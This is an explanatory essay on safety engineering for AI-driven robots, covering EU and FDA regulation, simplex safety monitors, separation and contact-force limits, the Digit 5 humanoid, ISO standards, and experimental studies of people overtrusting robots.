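The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. In July 2026, the EU decided that most of these duties would not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

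Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that this leaves workers in limbo for two years. But the same amending law postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for all such products to 2 August 2028. Machinery would have had to wait until then anyway, so the move adds no delay if the Commission is on time.

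Their concern about the content of the new rules is more convincing, because nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry the duties over. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act as evidence that they meet the machinery rules on high-risk AI, but as Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard can only explain how to meet a legal duty, not create one.

They also describe a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that a driver or safety representative could use to find out why. The Machinery Regulation will only partly fix this. Where its recording duty applies, the data is only for demonstrating compliance to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. That provision gives workers no right to see the data.

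### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include rehabilitation robots but not a robot that just serves tea. Since the end of 2022, American law has let it approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. In its guidance of December 2024 on devices with AI software, the FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts:

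1. a description of the planned changes;
2. a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results a new version must achieve;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The FDA thus agrees in advance how the manufacturer will produce evidence for each later version. The agreed tests are essentially a legally binding regression suite. A rehabilitation robot's plan might let the software vary its support between 10% and 40% of body weight if each new version passes set tests on recordings from patients of different ages and abilities. To go up to 60%, the manufacturer would generally have to go back to the FDA.

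A plan can include updates that the device installs automatically, so the model can change after release. But the manufacturer must describe the changes beforehand and know which tests would expose a bad one. That is feasible for changes to a level of support or a pull threshold. It is much harder for the adaptation to unforeseen events that Vassev and Hinchey have in mind, because a manufacturer can't write an acceptance test for a response to something nobody has thought of.

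## Can limits on speed, force and distance protect people without complete tests?

A speed limit applies even in situations nobody thought to test. If the motors can't move the tea robot's arm faster than 25 cm per second, the arm will stay within that limit when the person faints, a cat jumps onto the tray or an update goes wrong. Such limits are the main alternative to making robots cleverer. Engineers accept that they can't verify all of the software, and they enforce a few limits with a part small enough to check thoroughly.

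### A simple controller that can take over

Koopman and Wagner suggest a monitor and a simple fallback for learned software, which is an example of a *simplex architecture*. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the robot, and a simple, verified controller can brake it or hold it still. The monitor switches control to the simple controller when the robot gets close to a limit.

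It has to act before the robot reaches the limit, because braking takes time. Suppose the tea robot must never roll across a line around the armchair. It travels at up to 1 m/s and brakes evenly to a standstill in 0.3 seconds, which takes 0.15 m. The monitor checks the position every 0.1 seconds, and the robot can travel 0.10 m between checks. The monitor should therefore step in at 0.25 m from the line, and a short argument shows that this is enough:

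1. The robot starts more than 0.25 m from the line.
2. Before the next check it travels at most 0.10 m, whatever the complex controller does, so it has more than 0.15 m left.
3. If it is now within 0.25 m, the simple controller brakes and the robot stops in time.
4. If it isn't, the robot is back in the situation of step 1, and the argument repeats.

The proof depends on the top speed, the brakes, the interval between checks and the switch from one controller to the other, so retraining the complex controller doesn't weaken it, as with the fixed monitor on the gripper. The engineers still have to test the brakes on wet floors and with a full tray, but that takes far fewer tests than covering 244 million kinds of handover.

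Agility Robotics, the American maker of a humanoid called Digit, arrived at a similar design in stages. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, early versions had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over when communication with the controller broke down. Agility then moved to a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), a small dedicated industrial computer, on the robot itself. The PLC intervenes when the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. The falls show that safety equipment can itself create a hazard, so engineers have to verify how a safety layer behaves when part of it fails as well as when it works.

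### How much distance to keep

The line around the armchair stays where it is, but people move. The standards for robots that share space with people therefore add the distance a person could cover before the robot has stopped. In slightly simplified form, the minimum separation is

S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + a.

Here v_h is the speed of the person towards the robot and v_r the speed of the robot towards the person. The robot takes t_r to react and t_s to stop, and it travels a distance b while braking. The allowance a covers measurement errors and how far a hand can reach in before a sensor registers it. For a person walking briskly at 1.6 m/s and the robot from the previous example, the sum is:

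| Part | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot moves before it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot brakes | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | | 0.15 m |
| Total | | 1.04 m |

If the person comes closer than 1.04 m, the robot has to stop.

This formula is attractive because it assumes so little about people. The only fact about a person it uses is their speed, so a cautious newcomer and a careless veteran count the same, as does someone who turns round halfway or walks backwards while talking on the phone. The assumption that a hand stays on the cup for two seconds was much easier to break.

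Speed is still an assumption about people, though, and the result is quite sensitive to it and to the robot's own timing:

| Change to the example | Minimum separation |
|---|---|
| None | 1.04 m |
| Robot moves at 0.25 m/s, with the same brakes | 0.46 m |
| Person runs at 3 m/s | 1.60 m |
| Robot takes 0.5 seconds to react | 2.08 m |
| Robot takes 1 second to stop | 2.51 m |

A robot set up for walking adults could still be moving when a running child reaches it. Each extra tenth of a second in the robot's reaction time also adds 0.26 m to the distance it must keep from people. If it needed half a second to recognise a person, that distance would double, and in a narrow corridor the robot might never get past anyone.

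The formula doesn't stop people from walking into a stationary robot. It also can't apply to a handover, because the tea robot can't give someone a cup from a metre away.

### Limits on contact

When a robot's job involves touching people, engineers limit how hard it can press or hit. The main source for these limits is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each part of the body. *Robots that interact with humans*, a review of safety technologies, discusses it alongside the standards for care robots. For a steady squeeze, the force limit is 140 newtons on the hand and 65 on the face. For a brief impact, the limits are about twice as high, except on the head.

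Force and pressure need separate limits because a force that is harmless when spread over a large area can be painful when concentrated on a small one. A push of 100 newtons exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per cm² through a flat pad of 10 cm², but 500 newtons per cm² through a metal edge of 0.2 cm².

The specification also turns the force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. In a collision, the spring absorbs the energy of the impact, so ½μv² = F²/2k, and the highest permissible speed is

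v = F / √(μk).

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the masses of the body part (m_h) and the robot (m_r), with 1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r. For a brief impact on the chest, the specification's values are F = 280 newtons, k = 25,000 newtons per metre and m_h = 40 kg. If the tea robot's arm and cup have an effective mass of 5.5 kg, the speed limit is about 0.8 m/s. A machine with an effective mass of 60 kg would have to stay below about 0.36 m/s.

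The tea robot could combine both kinds of limit. It could cross the room at 1 m/s and slow down as it approaches the person. It could then make the last part of the movement at a speed and force too low to hurt the person if the arm hit them, so nobody would have to predict how they take the cup.

The limits come from experiments that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adult volunteers began to feel pain, so they do not apply equally well to everyone. A push that the volunteers found merely unpleasant may injure an 85-year-old with thin skin and fragile bones.

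### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

A small safety layer is easier to prove correct than a neural network, and Rashid (2026) proves a complete monitor correct in *LeanSafeHRC*. The monitor is written in Lean 4, a language in which the same code can be both run and used in proofs. In formal verification, engineers often prove something about a model and then run a separate program that may differ from it. Using the same code for both avoids this problem.

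The monitor receives the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, an emergency signal and some information about the robot's mode and whether anyone is present. It compares the measurements with four thresholds that the installer sets, assigns one of four risk levels, and chooses an action:

| Risk | Typical cause | Action chosen | Also permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | All values within limits | Continue | Slow down or stop |
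| Warning | Person fairly close, or robot too fast | Slow down | Either kind of stop |
| Danger | Person too close, or too much force | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop | Nothing else |

Rashid proves three main theorems, which hold for every combination of inputs and thresholds. First, the monitor only ever chooses an action that the policy permits. Second, it lets the robot continue unrestricted only if the computed risk is "safe". Third, it always chooses the mildest permitted action. The third theorem matters because the policy permits a stop at every risk level, so a monitor that stopped the robot all the time would satisfy the first two.

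In a case study of collaborative assembly, Rashid ran the monitor on seven situations. It let the robot continue in two, slowed it in two, triggered a protective stop in two and an emergency stop in one, all as intended. These runs add little to the theorems, which already cover them. The theorems are fairly modest too, since a careful reader could check the policy's 16 combinations of risk and action by hand. The approach should be more useful for longer rules, where a reader checking by hand would lose track.

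The proof covers only the numbers that reach the monitor. If a camera reports that a person is 2 m away when the real distance is 0.5 m, the monitor may let the robot carry on, and all three theorems still hold. Rashid leaves sensing out of scope and makes the installer responsible for choosing the thresholds. The monitor hasn't yet run on a physical robot or with live sensor data. It also judges each moment separately, and the theorems don't cover its response time, which strongly affects the separation formula.

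A fixed stop distance can be too short if a fault makes the robot move too fast. Suppose an installer sets the stop distance to 1.04 m and the warning distance to 1.4 m, and a fault then makes the robot travel at 2 m/s towards someone 1.5 m away. With the same brakes it needs 0.6 seconds to stop, and the formula requires a separation of 2.07 m, so the robot should already be stopping. But this matches one of Rashid's seven situations, a safe distance with excessive speed, in which the monitor only slows the robot down. The robot could still be moving when it reaches the person. Calculating the stop distance from the current speed would be a simple fix, but someone has to notice the problem first. The proof won't reveal it, because the failure is in validation rather than verification.

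### A robot that sits down

All of this depends on the robot being able to stop. An arm bolted to the floor can usually do so easily, because brakes can hold its joints when the power goes off. But a humanoid falls if someone cuts the power, because its motors have to keep correcting its balance to hold it upright.

Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) presented the company's newest humanoid on 15 September 2026. Digit 5 is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If its centre of gravity is about 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases about 1,140 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from nearly 12 m. The falling robot could hit someone 1.8 m away. A separation of 1.04 m wouldn't protect that person, because the formula holds only if a stopped robot stays where it is.

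Agility's earlier Digit robots worked behind physical barriers, but Digit 5 is supposed to work near people without them. This matters commercially because a warehouse can't put up a plexiglass enclosure for each of 150 robots, as Agility executive Daniel Diez points out in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). According to the company's release, quoted in Pearl's *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (2026), Digit 5 responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". The response depends on the kind of human presence it detects. In a promotional video described in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026), it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just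 One* (2026) gives 2027 as the shipping date.

The robot probably sits so that it can lose power without falling far. A *category 0 stop* cuts the power at once, while a *category 1 stop* keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest. An earlier Digit already had a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the robot's motors kept their power until it could stop without falling over. But a humanoid that has stopped on its feet still needs power to stay standing.

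Sitting down takes time and requires working motors, a charged battery and balance software. A humanoid's trusted controller therefore has to perform one of the robot's harder tasks, possibly just after something else has broken, so it can't be as simple as a brake. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. For the tea robot, a heavy base on wheels would be better, since it could simply cut its power.

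The safety controller itself can fail. In the earlier Digit, this was a PLC that met *performance level d*, which heise online translates into a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A fleet of 500 robots with that rating, each working 20 hours a day, would have between about one such failure every three years and nearly four a year. Most would probably harm nobody, because someone also has to be in the way at the time.

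Agility can't have established such a rate by running robots. That would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, and Claims Journal reports that the company's robots have run for just over 65,000. Even without a dangerous failure, those hours would only rule out rates above about one in 22,000 hours, so the rating has to rest on an analysis of the components. The hours are even weaker evidence about working close to people, because the robots worked behind barriers.

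### Detecting people

The safety controller can act only if it receives a signal that a person is there. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says that an approaching humanoid must first recognise her as a human, "not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself. Digit 5 recognises people with AI algorithms running on a dedicated Nvidia computer. When the safety layer acts therefore depends on a learned component, which may never have encountered a person lying on the floor or carrying a mattress.

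Engineers can avoid learned detection by treating every object as a person, because a laser scanner can measure the distance to an object without recognising it. But a robot that stops for every pillar and pallet gets little done, and frequent false alarms create pressure to weaken the safeguard. That kind of pressure led to Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe. A reasonable compromise is to ignore only objects that match a stored map of the building and treat everything else as a person. The robot would then lose time stopping for a new pallet, but stopping wouldn't hurt anyone.

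Where the robot does rely on learned detection, even a small error rate can lead to frequent misses across many encounters. Suppose it misses one person in 10,000, and 500 robots each meet someone 100 times a day. There would then be five misses a day. Adding a second detector with the same error rate, independent of the first, would reduce this to one miss in 2,000 days. In practice the two would often miss the same people, such as those half hidden behind a shelf, so the actual rate would lie in between.

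Agility is partnering with FORT Robotics to add equipment outside the robot that supports Digit 5. Koetsier describes a pendant that lets a human manager halt a robot at once, and systems that give the robot information its own sensors can't provide. A ceiling camera can see round a corner that blocks the robot's view, so its errors should overlap less with the robot's. The pendant is also useful, but it depends on somebody paying attention, which was the weak point in Tempe.

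Agility wants manufacturers to measure how well their AI detection models perform, identify when they fail, and keep checking after deployment for conditions that nobody anticipated. The safety layer therefore still has some of the statistical problem it was meant to avoid, but the problem is much smaller. Whether a person is within two metres has a clear answer, and a team can test its detector on millions of recorded images without endangering anyone. The recordings also stay useful for longer than recorded handovers, because a detector only has to find the person, regardless of why they moved that way.

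### Harm inside the limits

Suppose a care robot is lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair when its monitor intervenes. Stopping would leave the patient hanging in the air, and cutting the power might drop them. The robot should instead lower the patient onto the nearer surface, but then the simple controller has to know where the bed and the wheelchair are. A fallback can itself cause harm, as when Cruise's driverless car dragged the woman while pulling over.

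The contact limits don't fit this task either. Holding up a 70 kg person takes about 690 newtons, nearly five times the limit for a squeezed hand. The robot would need separate limits for intended contact and a way to tell which contact is intended. Rashid's monitor has no input for what the robot is carrying, and in an emergency it permits only an emergency stop. Rashid acknowledges that applications with different policies would need changes to the model and new proofs.

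Designers can often make stopping safer by changing the task. If the robot slides the patient across at bed height, never more than a few centimetres above a surface, a stop is uncomfortable but tolerable. Like the lid on the teacup, this makes stopping safer without requiring better perception. It doesn't work for every task, because some patients have to be lifted off the floor.

The limits don't protect people when the harm doesn't come from movement. A robot can bring someone the wrong medicine at 0.2 m/s, stop at the correct distance and hold out the tablets with a force of 3 newtons. The person may die even though the robot stayed within every limit. BSI, the British standards body, lists incorrect autonomous decisions alongside falling over as hazards of personal care robots. Yet Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from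 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety.

A small checkable rule can catch some of these errors. The robot could scan the barcode on the packet and open its gripper only if the code matches the prescription, however high its neural network's confidence score. This would stop it from delivering the wrong packet. The rule wouldn't help if the doctor had changed the prescription that morning, or if a visiting daughter had already given her father his tablets. Somebody has to think of each of these cases and write a separate rule for it.

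Limits work much better for collisions than for mistakes of meaning, because a moving machine injures people through a few known physical quantities, such as speed, force, pressure and heat, while nobody has a similar list of the ways in which an object that seems helpful can be the wrong one.

### What the standards cover

Three international standards matter most here, and which one applies depends on where the robot works. ISO 10218 covers factory arms. Its current edition, from 2025, includes the methods of ISO/TS 15066 and replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The change is sensible because the same arm can be safe holding a foam block and unsafe holding a knife.

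Robots like Digit don't fit those rules well. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility proposed a new standard for such robots, and the company is helping to write the ISO draft. Manufacturers know more than anyone about how these machines fall, but they also benefit from requirements that their own products already meet.

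The tea robot would come under ISO 13482, which is under revision as ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Current edition from 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition in force; replacement in final approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | Committee draft under review in June 2026 |

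Some robots do not fit clearly under any one of these standards. The draft standard for balancing robots excludes home use and refers readers to ISO 13482 for it, so a humanoid in a home kitchen comes under different rules from the same humanoid in a warehouse. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 excludes medical devices (ISO, 2014), and a robot that lifts patients may count as one. Digit 5 could well reach customers before the standard for machines of its kind is finished.

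Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, has criticised the revision of ISO 13482. In a May 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, Lee argues that safety in a home depends on how the robot and the person change each other's behaviour. The standard mentions related hazards, such as unpredictability and wrong autonomous decisions, but Lee says it has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that come from the interaction itself.

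The complaint about enforcement is wrongly aimed at ISO, whose standards are voluntary. Only a law, such as the EU's Machinery Regulation, can compel anyone to follow them. The complaint about test methods is stronger. A manufacturer can measure contact force with a standard instrument and compare it with a limit, but no comparable procedure would show that residents have stopped watching the cup after three months. Lee also rejects avoiding the problem by approving the robot only for tidy rooms and healthy adults, because visitors, pets, clutter and frail residents are normal in a home.

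Lee asks whose way of walking should set the baseline. The limits in this section are already based on particular people, since the formula assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and the contact limits reflect what hurts healthy adults. According to Lee, older people are often the main intended users of care robots, but the working groups that shape the standard don't systematically include them. A committee could correct part of this with ordinary engineering, by measuring pain thresholds and reaching movements in people over 80 and publishing separate values. It could also require a second round of handover trials after three months of daily use, with a maximum number of early releases and spills. These trials would be slow and expensive and would still cover only a sample of cases, but they would at least include the people who will use the robots.

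## Do people trust robots more than the evidence supports?

Someone who takes a cup from the tea robot has to decide whether to watch the gripper or keep watching television. Limits on speed and force prevent some injuries, but for many other mistakes the person is the last safeguard. Tests cannot cover every situation, so the manufacturer cannot give people a complete list of the ones in which the robot fails and they need to pay attention. Even the engineers know only some of the robot's limits, and its users usually know fewer. Safety therefore depends partly on how well people judge when the robot might fail.

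### Misuse and disuse

The usual terms for trusting a machine too much or too little come from research on automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes *misuse*, in which people unknowingly violate an assumption the machine depends on and rely on it when they shouldn't, from *disuse*, in which they reject something it can do. *Calibrated trust* is reliance that matches what the machine can do, and *overtrust* is reliance beyond that.

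| | Robot can do the task | Robot can't do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Person relies on it | Appropriate reliance | Misuse |
| Person doesn't rely on it | Disuse | Appropriate caution |

The tea robot's engineers assumed a two-second grip. A user who doesn't know this and lets go after one second is misusing the robot. Another user, with weak hands, might stop using the robot after one spill and carry the kettle instead. This is disuse, and it could lead to a worse scald. Lee and See point out that reliance is often a matter of degree, as when someone half watches the cup.

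Users can't calibrate their trust perfectly if nobody knows exactly what the robot can do. They can at most match their trust to the evidence, and one overall level of trust isn't enough for that. The robot that learned to let go at a gentle pull became safer for the resident but more dangerous to visitors, so the resident's well-founded trust would be a poor guide for a visitor.

### A robot in a staged fire

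The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from an experiment at Georgia Tech, which Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) describe in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. According to the university's own account, Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, it went like this:

1. Volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it, and nobody told them the real purpose of the study.
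2. On the way, some of them saw the robot enter the wrong room and circle twice.
3. They filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed, while artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm.
4. When they opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in was marked with exit signs.

The main experiment had 26 participants, and half of them had seen the robot get lost a few minutes earlier. All 26 followed it. The researchers then tried more serious faults on another 16 people. Computerworld reports that five people followed the robot after seeing it break down, and Gizmodo describes what six others did when it directed them to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Subtracting these from the totals that Robinette gave to R&D World accounts for the remaining five:

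| Condition | Followed | Waited with the robot | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or roundabout guidance earlier | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Breakdown earlier | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Directed to a dark room | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remaining participants | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 2 | 3 |

The result for the 26 is weaker evidence of overtrust than it seems, because the robot was pointing to an exit. Gizmodo suggests that people may have thought it was sending them away from the fire. A robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room might still have the right emergency exit in its memory. The dark room is better evidence, since it had no visible way out, but only six people faced that choice. Four of them failed to leave, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 22% to 96%. All six later said they wouldn't trust the robot again.

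The researchers themselves raised several objections, according to *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* in The Christian Science Monitor. Participants may have realised that they weren't in danger, or followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. Young students may also trust technology more than other people do. Students in a university building have good reason to expect the experimenters to keep them safe, so some of their trust may have been in the experimenters rather than the robot. A later paper from the same research programme, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), acknowledges that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment.

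The experiment is fairly good evidence that one earlier mistake won't stop people from following an official-looking robot when they have little time to think. It is poor evidence of how many would do so in a real fire, where other people would also influence them. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which most people followed a crowd running to a different exit instead of following the robot.

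### A robot at the dormitory door

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They put a small wheeled robot at the doors of two Harvard dormitories, where signs warned residents not to let strangers in. A hidden operator had the robot ask passers-by to open the door. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery for "Robot Grub", a made-up company.

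| Robot's request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The cookies raised the share of individuals who let the robot in from 19% to 76%, although the cookies were no evidence that the robot was harmless. Groups were also much more willing than individuals to let it in.

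Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which is probably too broad. In 15 of the 72 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, either at the door or in the interview afterwards, and in 13 of those they had helped it. Anyone who thought of a bomb at the door wasn't underestimating the danger. They may have assumed that someone else would deal with it, as Booth and colleagues also suggest. One woman said she had helped only so that she could share the video on Snapchat.

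The study did not compare the robot with a human stranger, and people are often careless about doors. Booth and colleagues cite a US report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The robot's success may therefore reflect careless door security as much as trust in robots.

### Losing trust after one mistake

Other experiments found that a single failure made many people less willing to use a robot. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people online to find their way out of two virtual buildings, one after the other, with or without a robot guide. In one experiment, participants stood to lose a $1 bonus if they were slow. In the other, they had to imagine an emergency they would survive only by getting out within 60 seconds.

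| People who chose the robot the first time | Gave it up after good guidance | Gave it up after poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 5 of 30 | 18 of 60 |
| Emergency | 1 of 30 | 29 of 60 |

In the emergency version, about half of the people whose robot failed refused its help the second time. The robot always performed equally well or badly in both buildings, so they were right to give up on a bad guide, even though their refusal looks like disuse. The 31 people who kept using the failed robot came closer to misusing it.

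The bonus version also revealed a gap between what people say and what they do, so a questionnaire alone can't establish whether people will rely on a robot. Of the 60 people with a poor guide, only 24 said after the second round that they had trusted it, but 42 had used it again. Some did so out of curiosity, and others because they thought a bad guide was better than none. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes a similar gap in an earlier experiment by Salem and others, in which people rated a faulty robot as less reliable but were just as willing to carry out its odd requests.

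A better example of disuse comes from a study in which the robot did succeed after its first failure. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 either on the robot or on the toss of a coin. Their choice and their confidence in it gave a score from −5, very confident in the coin, to 5, very confident in the robot. Five groups first saw the robot fail, and their average scores changed as follows:

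| First video | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushes the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 |
| Freezes for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Puts a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Puts a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Puts a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |

Anyone who switched to the coin after a failure gave up on a robot that was about to succeed, and risked $2 for no benefit. But after two successful videos, 310 of the 326 participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. By the zero-failure formula, two successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 78%, so people who relied mainly on the videos regained their confidence much faster than the evidence justified.

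More important for safety, clumsy movements damaged trust the most and smoothly handling the wrong object damaged it the least. Some 42% of those who saw the flask go into the bin thought the robot had completed its task. The evidence that the failures affected trust differently is weak, because the result narrowly missed the study's significance threshold after correction for multiple tests, and participants watched a video rather than using a robot. If the pattern is real, users could keep trusting a care robot that smoothly delivers the wrong tablets but lose trust in one that drops the right ones.

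### What affects trust most

Robinette, Howard and Wagner cite a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies, by Hancock and others, which found 11 relevant papers on trust in robots. Robots that performed better tended to earn more trust, and performance was the factor most strongly associated with it. But the correlation was 0.34, so performance explains only about 12% of the variation in trust, and most of the differences between people and situations must come from other factors.

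Lewis, Sycara and Walker conclude in their review, *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, that reliability and faults are also the most important influences on whether people use automation. Some of the evidence they discuss suggests that trust depends only on recent experience. In one experiment, trust started to recover while the faults were still happening. Distrust also spread from a faulty function to others controlled by the same subsystem, but not to independent ones.

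Performance has the strongest effect on trust, but people can respond only to the performance they see. If the tea robot scalds someone only once in several years, every cup it serves before then gives people a reason to trust it more. People can become less cautious as a result, as the Tempe safety operator may have done.

### Robots that respond to people

A robot that adapts smoothly may gain trust faster than it gains reliability. In a 2021 experiment, *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust*, people who saw a robot as more adaptive also tended to trust it more. That trust may be reasonable, since a robot that adapts well often does its job better. But people may also trust a robot more when its responsiveness makes it pleasant without making it better at its job.

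Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested two versions of a small talking robot that helped people solve a detective puzzle. The neutral version gave basic guidance and otherwise answered questions. The responsive one also offered encouragement and help when a person seemed stuck or frustrated. The main analysis covered 24 people:

| | Neutral robot | Responsive robot |
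|---|---|---|
| Trust, first questionnaire (0 to 100) | 39 | 67 |
| Trust, second questionnaire (0 to 100) | 59 | 77 |
| Perceived reliability (0 to 100) | 40 | 65 |
| Breakdowns in communication, share of exchanges | 25% | 22% |
| Puzzle accuracy | 60% | 66% |

People rated the responsive robot as far more reliable, although it misheard them about as often and their answers were not measurably better. We would expect this if a robot's manner can lead people to trust it more than its performance justifies.

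The study is a pilot, though, and Heron and Lau left out five people whose conversations with the robot had largely failed. With those people included, the estimated effect on trust fell from about 15 points to 7, and the data were consistent with no effect. The responsive robot also gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral one, so it may have deserved some of the extra trust. The study had too few people to show whether the responsive robot improved puzzle accuracy. It could have raised accuracy by as much as 25 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 13.

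People probably still trust robots more than the evidence supports, because trust grows so quickly. Heron and Lau's sessions lasted about half an hour, whereas a household would need roughly two years of tea without an early release to show that the tea robot lets go too early in fewer than one in 1,000 handovers. As a robot adapts, it could also make fewer of the clumsy movements that hurt trust most in the video study, but still misjudge what the person needs. A direct test would follow the same users for months and record how closely they watch the robot and how often it fails.

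### Remedies

A robot should not look more capable or more official than it is. The cookies at the dormitory are the clearest evidence that appearance matters. Booth and colleagues also report that several people in the staged fire gave the robot's illuminated sign as a reason for following it. These results show that a misleading appearance increases compliance. A modest appearance would probably reduce it, but could also lead to disuse. Individuals mostly ignored the undisguised robot at the dormitory, and many said they didn't know what it was for.

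**Stating the limits.** Manufacturers could tell users what they tested and what they didn't. In the nearest test of this in the staged fire, people followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it had broken down. Lewis and colleagues report that faults don't necessarily reduce trust when people know about them in advance. This suggests that disclosing limits needn't cause disuse, but not that it prevents misuse, since people might also keep trusting a robot because they ignored the warning. Specific statements are probably more useful than general ones. A visitor who reads "Not tested with people who nudge the cup before taking it" knows what to avoid, unlike one who reads only "the robot may make mistakes".

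Explanations may make a robot more persuasive without making it more reliable. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that explanations made people in a simulation more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd, which is dangerous if the robot is wrong. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, argue that social skills without transparency can cause blind trust. They also warn that explanations from language models can be convincing without reflecting how the robot reached its decision. Their position paper proposes a direction for design but does not test it.

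**Showing uncertainty.** A robot that asks for help already shows some uncertainty, but the experiments described earlier measured success at tasks, not trust. A warning light would be simpler, and some invented numbers show how it could help or harm. In the earlier example of watchful and inattentive users, the tea robot lets go too early 1,000 times in a million handovers. Suppose a light comes on before 900 of these releases, and the person watches only when it is on.

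| Person | Spills per million handovers |
|---|---|
| Always watchful, no light | 50 |
| Inattentive, no light | 500 |
| Watches only when the light is on | 95 |

The light would protect someone who had stopped paying attention, but someone who had been watching every time and now relied on the light would have nearly twice as many spills. It would also help least in situations nobody foresaw, where the robot may be wrong despite high confidence.

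Aroyo and colleagues call for education that helps people recognise when they trust a machine too much. General knowledge is unlikely to be enough, because Lewis and colleagues describe misplaced trust among skilled experts and airline pilots as well as beginners. Seeing a robot fail isn't always enough either. In the staged fire, only an error during the emergency itself persuaded people not to follow the robot, and some still followed it. Training may therefore work best in the situation where the person will need it. The tea robot's user could practise with lukewarm water and a robot that sometimes lets go too early on purpose. They could repeat the exercise every few months, since trust can return after a couple of successes.
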